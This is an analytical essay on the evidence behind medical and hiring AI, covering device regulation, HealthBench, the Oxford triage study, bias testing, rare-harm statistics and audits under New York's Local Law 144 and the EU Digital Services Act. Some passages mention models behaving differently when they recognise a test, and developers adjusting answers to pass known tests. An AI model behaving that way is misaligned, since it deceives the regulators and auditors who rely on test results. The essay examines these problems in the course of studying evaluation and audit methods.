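EU law on medical devices requires a manufacturer to show, with clinical evidence, that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer can use published studies, data on an equivalent device or its own tests. The law normally requires clinical studies of the device itself only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and even those studies need not be randomised. For diagnostic software, good results on stored patient data can be enough. A notified body checks the evidence for most such software, and the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data once the device is on sale.

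In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. It may ask for clinical data but often accepts tests on stored images. New types of device and the riskiest ones face stricter procedures. For example, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the images went through a prospective study of 900 people. According to Sánchez, it found 87.2% of cases and correctly identified 90.7% of people without the disease. But Epic's first sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA authorisation, and most chatbots that give general health advice also have none.

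Few authorised devices have evidence from randomised trials. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices and found clinical performance studies for 56% of them. The summaries for another 24% stated that no such study had been done. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial. Of the devices with a clinical study, 29% had results broken down by sex and 23% by age. A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 3.6% of 692 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Some manufacturers may have results that the summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing a product often cannot see them.

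Published evidence on medical AI in Europe is improving from a low level. In 2020, researchers in the Netherlands found peer-reviewed studies for 36 of 100 AI products for radiology on the European market. A follow-up in 2025 found such studies for 114 of 173 products. Many of these studies measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

From August 2028, AI medical devices that a notified body must assess will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. The industry had asked for a single procedure under device law, and the European Parliament had proposed moving devices out of the Act's direct scope, but the 2026 amendment adopted neither proposal. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry association, complained that industrial AI had received an exemption but medical devices had not.

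The amendment lets the Commission limit requirements of the AI Act that duplicate device law, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed a reform of device law that would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

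Device law concentrates on whether benefits outweigh risks for the intended patients, and a device can pass that test on average while working less well for one group. The industry reasonably objects to writing similar files twice, but before treating the two laws' data requirements as equivalent, the Commission should make sure that manufacturers would still have to examine results by group.

### When a trial supports the next version

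Regulators can approve some updates in advance. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Changes that follow the plan need no new clearance. Similarly, under the AI Act, a system that continues to learn after sale needs no new conformity assessment for changes that the original assessment covered. Permission to sell a new version does not show that a trial of an earlier version is still good evidence for it.

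A trial of one version supports claims about the next if the new version would have led doctors to make much the same decisions for the same kinds of patients. Developers can test part of this on stored data. Suppose a company runs two versions of its breast screening software on 1,000 mammograms with cancer. The old version flags 900 and the new one flags 910, catching 40 cancers that the old one missed but missing 30 that the old one caught. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection rate is about −0.6 to +2.6 percentage points, which is fair evidence that the new version's rate is at most 1 point lower. But if most of the 30 are fast-growing cancers, patients could still be worse off, so radiologists should look at those cases individually.

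The company also has to check images without cancer. In MASAI the risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. If a new version gives lower scores and the threshold stays the same, more women will have only one reader, even if the software ranks the images as well as before. A version that marks many more suspicious spots might cause unnecessary recalls or lead radiologists to ignore the marks.

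Stored data cannot show how radiologists will respond to such changes. If the company changes what radiologists see, or offers the software for younger women or in countries where only one person reads each scan, it needs at least a new prospective study. If it claims that the new version prevents more interval cancers than the old one, it needs a new trial.

The second Epic model differed so much from the first that the old results could not be used to judge its accuracy. Local tuning makes evaluation harder still, because it gives each hospital its own variant. All four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not determine how well it works without tuning. A hospital also cannot copy another's settings. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of the analysed cases at Emory, but it would have caught a smaller share in Michigan, where a threshold of 14 was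 needed to catch 60%.

Trials are slow compared with the pace of software changes. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out more than three years later. A screening programme could shorten the delay by making randomisation routine. Each time it installs a major update, it could randomly assign some women to the old version for a few months. It could then compare recalls and detected cancers straight away, and interval cancers two years later.

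## Testing general-purpose chatbots for harm to health and rights

The software in the Swedish breast-screening trial did one job, and the researchers could count the cancers it missed. The same chatbot may explain a blood test, summarise job applications and talk to someone about a divorce, and each use could harm people in a different way. A tester has to choose which uses to examine, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the rest.

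A chatbot's answers are also harder to score than the decisions of a CV-screening tool, which either selects or rejects a candidate. A single answer might contain good advice, a serious omission and a misleadingly cheerful tone. Some conversations become harmful only after an hour. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a careful study is often out of date by the time it is published.

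Users can also change a system's behaviour. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, asked an image generator for pictures of women from four ethnic groups while varying a setting that users control. At the lowest value, a classifier rated the pictures about equally sexualised for every group. At higher values, the rating for Latina women rose steeply while the others hardly changed, so a developer who tested only the lowest value would have missed the disparity.

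Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens every result based on artificial conversations.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench, a widely used test of health advice, in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own marking scheme. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the schemes, which have 48,562 criteria in total. The chatbot answers the last message in each conversation. A second language model, GPT-4.1, then checks the answer against the criteria, each of which carries up to 10 points or a penalty, according to TechRound.

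Suppose a man writes that his father has had chest pain for an hour and asks which painkiller to give him. The scheme might award 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for plain language, and deduct 8 for suggesting they wait. A plainly worded answer that tells him to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about other symptoms gets 15 of the 20 available points, or 0.75. A plainly worded answer that asks about other symptoms but suggests waiting gets 2 points, or 0.1.

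The marking scheme separates these two answers well, but averaging over many conversations obscures the difference. A model that scores 0.75 every time averages 75 out of 100, and giving the dangerous answer once in every hundred conversations would lower that average by less than one point.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the medical model Baichuan-M3 scored 65.1 on HealthBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 63.3. On the 1,000 hardest conversations they scored 44.4 and 42.0, whereas the best models scored below 32 when OpenAI selected that subset. This is progress, but a score of 65 does not mean that 65% of the answers were safe or that 35% were dangerous. The worst answers also matter more to a safety claim than the average score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of earlier models, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third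 lower than the average, and that the models were unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information.

One subset of HealthBench grades 3,671 conversations on only 34 criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending people to emergency care. Several doctors validated each criterion. A provider that wants to show that its chatbot recognises emergencies would do better to report its results on this subset than its total score.

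A language model generated most of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, so the benchmark measures how well a chatbot replies to a message that somebody else has prepared. It cannot show whether a worried person would have mentioned the important symptom, or what that person would do after reading the reply.

### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

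The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, this is good evidence that the chatbots caused the difference in naming conditions.

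The transcripts show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from what people typed. Participants left important information out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and they added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. More of the loss came after the chatbot answered. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones, since 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

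The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also did not indicate which scenarios real people would find hard, and for naming conditions the two sets of scores were unrelated.

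However, the participants received £2.25 to imagine they were ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The study also covers only ten common conditions. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for information that people leave out.

### Tests of newer models

Most tests of 2026 models leave out the human user, so they cannot show whether the gap has closed. The best-known test is of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. They compared the 960 answers with the urgency ratings three doctors had assigned. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* says the study found significant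 limitations in how the chatbot handled acute problems.

According to the Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context. By contrast, John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, called for a controlled trial before any company releases such a product.

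Some evidence supports OpenAI's objection. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the test on other current models. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 gave the right level of urgency in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter from A to D, and in 25 of 25 when it could answer in its own words. Its overall accuracy rose only from 64.1% to 68.2%, so the format can create an apparent failure but does not explain most of the errors. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. They also wrote the patients' messages themselves, so their result doesn't address the Oxford study's finding that people often left out important facts.

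Two developers' approaches are meant to reduce that problem by having the chatbot ask more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 Americans asked their own health questions to an ordinary chatbot and to one designed to ask for missing context. They preferred the second, and their conversations with it were longer (4.5 turns against 3.7). The comparison did not measure whether participants made better decisions, and people can prefer a chatbot that gives them worse advice.

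*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. Participants were randomly assigned to prepare for a doctor's appointment with a basic chatbot or one of two more structured ones. Doctors rated the structured versions as more comprehensive and all three as similarly safe. Users of the structured versions more often said they felt prepared. This supports the claim that a better design helps people prepare, at least in their own opinion. The study does not show that any of the chatbots is better than none, since everyone in the comparison used one. It also tested a safer use of chatbots than deciding whether to make an appointment.

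Closer successors to the Oxford study are on their way. One registered trial in China compares people who use the DeepSeek chatbot with people who use a search engine (Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*). Another, run by Lahore University of Management Sciences, compares a standard chatbot with a structured one designed to fix the failures described above (Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*). Until such results appear, a provider whose model does well on HealthBench has shown that the model has extensive medical knowledge, but not that the public can use it safely.

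### Emotional use and mental health

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. A bad answer could harm any of them. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because people already in distress may turn to a chatbot.

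Identifying the effects chatbots have on their users requires an experiment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

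The most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonelier used the chatbot more. Something that happened during the month, such as a break-up, could still have made a person both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

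Participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused these changes. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have produced them.

Random assignment does allow some causal conclusions about design. At the same amount of daily use, people who used a voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics. These effects were tiny. For example, the neutral voice lowered loneliness by 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of the usual spread between participants.

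Even this comparison is imperfect, because the version affected how long people used the chatbot. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time compares people who may differ in other ways, and leaves out any harm the voice causes by keeping people talking. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

Researchers could test the effect of heavy use directly by asking a random half of regular users to cut down for a month, but they would still learn little about rare crises. One trial had 981 participants, most of whom used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial of that size would include, on average, about one such case.

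A different kind of test checks whether chatbots recognise a crisis when somebody describes one. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave chatbots case descriptions at four levels of urgency, with 28 responses at each level. GPT-5 recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases, but so would a chatbot that called everything an emergency. It got only 2 of 28 right at the second-lowest level and 45.5% overall, and on average it rated cases 0.6 of a level too urgent. Too much caution is the safer error here, but it can send people to crowded emergency departments or lead them to ignore the advice. Because each case was a single message, the test could not show whether a chatbot would notice someone's condition getting worse over weeks of conversation.

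### How a bias test can miss unequal treatment

Fairness metrics for hiring tools compare decisions, but chatbots often don't make any. Zollo and colleagues studied a case where the model only summarises CVs and a manager decides whom to interview. They had GPT-4o invent 250 CVs without names for a social worker's job. They made four copies of each, identical except for a typically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name and a matching email address.

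Five small language models summarised the CVs. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures how many of a summary's words overlap with those of a reference summary. Every model scored almost equally across the groups, with differences of at most 0.02, and Llama-2-7B scored highest overall. A company could have chosen Llama-2-7B based on these scores and reported that it had tested the model for bias.

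Another language model then played the manager. Given Llama-2-7B's summaries, it invited white candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones, although the CVs were the same. With Gemma-2's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 points. To test whether the simulated manager was reacting to the names themselves, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise CVs without names and added the names afterwards. Most of the bias disappeared, so it had come mainly from the summaries.

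One pair of summaries, written by a third model, shows how ROUGE failed to detect this. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored higher (0.42) than the one for "John Harris" (0.33), but Harris got the interview. His summary was longer and more positive, and it included a word that suggested emotional intelligence. ROUGE measured similarity to a reference text, but the decision depended on the impression the summary made on the reader.

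Zollo and colleagues did not claim to have simulated hiring realistically, and no human manager took part. A gap of 5 points is only about 12 of 250 CVs. The experiment is good evidence that equal benchmark scores can coexist with unequal treatment, but it cannot show how common this is in real companies. The researchers found that comparing the length, tone and key words of the summaries would have identified the less biased model, although it is easier to choose such measures once the answer is known. Paul and Nandy, whose code compares eight features of a chatbot's replies, call those features "a floor on checkability" because they miss any bias they do not measure.

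Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke offensive answers, has a similar weakness. Zollo and colleagues had seven language models write 1,000 provocative questions each and put versions about women to four chatbots. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B gave toxic answers most readily, but on those written by Mistral-7B alone it seemed the least biased of the four. In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than a smaller version when the offensive question came first, but more biased when the question followed a few ordinary exchanges about maths or health. Testers therefore need to report who or what wrote the questions and what came before them in the conversation.

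Newer work tests models on the medical task itself. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea, changing only the patient's demographic details. It used cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, because companies are most likely to build those into symptom checkers. The models treated the same symptoms as more urgent for some groups than for others. This finding bears more directly on the right to equal treatment than any score for stereotypes does. However, all 630 answers concern one set of symptoms. Repeating the question 30 times per group makes the result precise for that case, but other illnesses might show no gap or the opposite one.

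### Which risks have no test

Some researchers start from the law and look for tests to match. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) takes the six ethical principles in the AI Act's preamble, derives technical requirements from each and matches these to existing benchmarks, which developers can run. But where the available benchmarks are poor, a model can get a respectable score under a heading such as fairness without much evidence that it is fair.

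In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks by the 22 capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists as possible sources of systemic risk. A question could count towards more than one of these.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
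| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Ability to help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |

The large numbers make the testing look more thorough than it is. Most of the questions in the first row come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and any wrong answer counted as making something up. BBQ, a benchmark that uses ambiguous questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes, supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias. It covers nine characteristics from a mainly Western point of view and does not test how a model summarises a CV.

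Prandi and colleagues also calculate that 88.2% of the questions are relevant to the risk of harmful manipulation, but they reach that figure by counting questions about bias and invented facts. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test manipulation itself.

The zeros mean only that six public benchmarks lack such questions, and developers also run specialised tests of their own. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on SecureBio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but the study did not include it among the six. The study is therefore better evidence that popular benchmarks are insufficient than that nobody tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

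None of the 22 categories is about privacy, fair procedures or the quality of medical advice, so a set of benchmarks could cover the whole list and still miss all three. Tools that help companies work out their duties under the AI Act have a similar gap. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that only 3 of 12 tools cover the fundamental rights impact assessment, while 6 cover the provider's duties.

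### How many clean conversations a rare harm requires

Where a good test exists, the number of trials limits what it can show. The rule of thumb for zero harms comes from a short calculation. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

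(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations if none contains a dangerous answer, or about 47,000 if one does.

Published tests are too small to rule out rare failures. GPT-5 missed none of 28 urgent psychiatric cases in one study, but the study's confidence interval allows for a miss rate of up to about 12%. A chatbot that gave no dangerous answers in the 5,000 HealthBench conversations could still give one in about every 1,700 conversations, or 600,000 in a billion. Establishing a rate of no more than 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, and even that rate could mean 10,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations.

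The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. The 960 answers in the ChatGPT Health study came from 60 cases, and a model that gets one version of a case right will probably get the others right too. For estimating a rare failure, the study's effective sample size may be closer to 60 than to 960. If the person or model marking the answers notices only 80% of the dangerous ones, the number of clean trials required rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

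The trials must also resemble real use. A developer can generate 30,000 simulated conversations in a day, but the simulated patients in Oxford behaved so differently from real ones that a limit based on such conversations might not apply to the public. Conversations drawn from real use avoid this problem, but reading them raises privacy questions.

Sampling real conversations at random is inefficient when the danger is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves someone in crisis. A random sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 of these, and even if the chatbot handled all 30 safely, it could still be failing one in ten people in crisis. If the developer instead tests 3,000 realistic crisis conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate in a crisis is probably below 1 in 1,000, so failures in crises probably number fewer than one per million conversations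 overall. This is a much better use of the same effort, as long as the developer knows how common crises are and has not overlooked another equally dangerous kind of conversation.

As with medical software, a chatbot's clean record counts in favor of its next version only if that version responds in much the same way. The developer may have to show that it does every few months.

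## Auditing a system from outside

OpenAI wrote HealthBench and also sells chatbots that HealthBench scores. An outside audit should reduce this kind of conflict of interest, but how much depends on who pays the auditor, which criteria apply and what the auditor can see.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) sorts the checks on large online platforms by who carries them out. It treats a platform's own risk assessment as a first-party audit. An audit by a firm under contract to the platform is a second-party audit, although the law calls such an audit independent. Only regulators and approved researchers count as third parties. Under New York City's hiring law, an "independent" auditor may have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

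Audit criteria can be narrow or wide. The New York law requires at least a comparison of selection rates, and an auditor need not check anything else. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by people who carry out such audits, adds criteria on how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. A company where nobody is responsible for the tool could pass an audit on the narrow criteria but fail one on the wider criteria.

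### What each kind of access can support

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access. For the council's CV tool, the options might look like this:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | A claim this could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Submit CVs and read the scores | The tool gives some women lower scores than men with the same CV |
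| Data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Examine training data, design choices and the firm's own tests | The firm trained the tool on biased hiring decisions |
| The model itself ("white-box") | Search its parameters for weaknesses, study its internal workings, retrain it | The model has memorised personal data that a filter normally hides |
| The organisation around it | Interview recruiters, watch them work, read complaint files | Recruiters correct bad scores, and complaints lead to new decisions |

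Outputs alone can prove a violation. Without access to Facebook's algorithm, Global Witness showed that job ads on the platform reached very different shares of women and men. But outputs are poor evidence that no violation exists. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects anyone whose CV contains a combination of words found in 1 CV in 10,000. An auditor who submits 1,000 random CVs has about a 10% chance of including at least one such CV.

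An auditor with access to the model can search for failures more efficiently, by calculating which small changes to an input would most affect the result and making those that bring it closer to a failure. Casper and colleagues also recommend briefly retraining the model on a few examples, because harmful abilities the developer thought it had removed sometimes return.

Studying a model's internal workings can occasionally give evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal signals whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against the problem than a set of harmless answers. However, one failed attempt to find the signal does not prove its absence, and these methods are still imperfect.

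For checking many health claims, documents about a system are more useful than its parameters. A doctor could have spotted from a good description alone that Epic's first sepsis model relied on billing codes and antibiotic orders.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends output-only tests as the minimum for an informative audit, because they provide concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, which documents alone do not. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum need not be sufficient. The disagreement with industry is sharper. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. That is reasonable if an auditor wants to show that a tool treats matched CVs differently, but not if they must rule out rare failures.

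Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own procedures on the company's servers without copying the parameters, or having them work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already see confidential records under contracts that forbid disclosure.

### What New York's audits calculate

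New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law requiring audits of AI. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses.

For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) criticised this measure because it ignores most of the distribution. The researchers worked at Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

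The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but it mostly removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

### How few employers published an audit

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had published the required notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

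These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered, and 23 of the 26 that replied to a follow-up survey said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

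Several auditors told researchers that they had clients, employers who paid for an audit and kept it private, and that many of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. But only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, the rule's threshold. Selective publication would explain the difference, although the auditors' accounts do not show how common it is.

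An employer has a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The fine for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The audit mandate therefore discourages publication most when the result would be most useful to applicants.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

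This is consistent with the earlier figure of 9 in 386. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8 about half the time. Counting reports with a low ratio can exaggerate the problem, because a single low ratio may come from chance in a small group. However, counting individual ratios can hide a serious problem.

Missing data are a more basic weakness. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would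 be 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in every audit that reported how many people were missing, and found that about 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assigned the missing people to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share was still 28%.

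Some audits gave little evidence about the tool because of the data they used. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies, so the audit may include few or none of that employer's own applicants. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and at least one auditor used software to generate random scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is.

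One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to enforce the law, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

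The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law.

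The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to the news site Hoodline (2026). This is very weak evidence that employers complied, since many people who tried to complain would have reached the wrong office.

The city has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools, as DLA Piper reports. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority (WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026)). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These measures may increase the number of published audits, but they do not change what the auditor has to calculate.

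### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much broader scope. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists four kinds of risk that platforms must assess every year: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and harms related to gender-based violence, public health and wellbeing. An outside auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each of the platform's duties. An auditor that cannot reach an opinion must explain why.

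The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Some auditors withheld a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was then investigating, so their reports were less informative about the areas where regulators had the most serious doubts.

A positive opinion on the duty to reduce risks is also easily mistaken for evidence that the risks have fallen. Suppose a video platform identifies lost sleep among teenagers as a risk and introduces a reminder to stop watching at midnight. An auditor can establish that the platform wrote the risk assessment and that the reminder appears, but finding out whether teenagers sleep more would take an experiment that compares users with and without the reminder.

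The law gives auditors little help in judging a platform's risk assessment. According to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), the law does not specify how to assess the risks, which rights should come first or which indicators would be credible evidence of a violation. Two auditors could therefore reach different opinions about the same platform because one thinks it should have measured how often it wrongly deleted posts and the other accepts a written policy on free expression.

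The EU's detailed audit rules borrow some concepts from accounting. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes a draft that required auditors to consider inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. In financial audits, these are roughly the chance that something goes wrong, the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and the chance that the auditor misses it too. If they are 60%, 50% and 20%, the chance of an undetected problem is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%. Accountants can base such estimates on long experience with invoices and errors, but estimates of the risk that a recommendation algorithm discourages people from speaking freely would mostly be guesses.

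Random sampling can make part of the audit more reliable. Suppose an auditor draws 400 deleted posts at random and lawyers find that 20 were lawful. The share of all deleted posts that were lawful is then probably between 3% and 8%. If the platform had picked the 400 posts, the result would describe only those posts.

Regulators can act faster than an annual audit. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a programme that rewarded users with points for watching videos. It suspected that TikTok had launched the programme in France and Spain without properly assessing the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the programme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. The Commission was able to act on a suspected failure to assess risk, without establishing that the programme had harmed anyone's mental health.

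### When auditors see the wrong data or the wrong system

All these methods depend on the auditor examining the system people actually face. A company can prevent this without falsifying any records. Suppose a provider sells its CV tool to ten employers, each with 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. At three employers, the tool selects 48% of the women and 50% of the men. At the other seven, it selects 35% of the women and 50% of the men. An auditor who receives data from only the first three calculates an impact ratio of 0.96, but the ratio for all ten is 0.78.

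A company can also adjust its system to pass the tests. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

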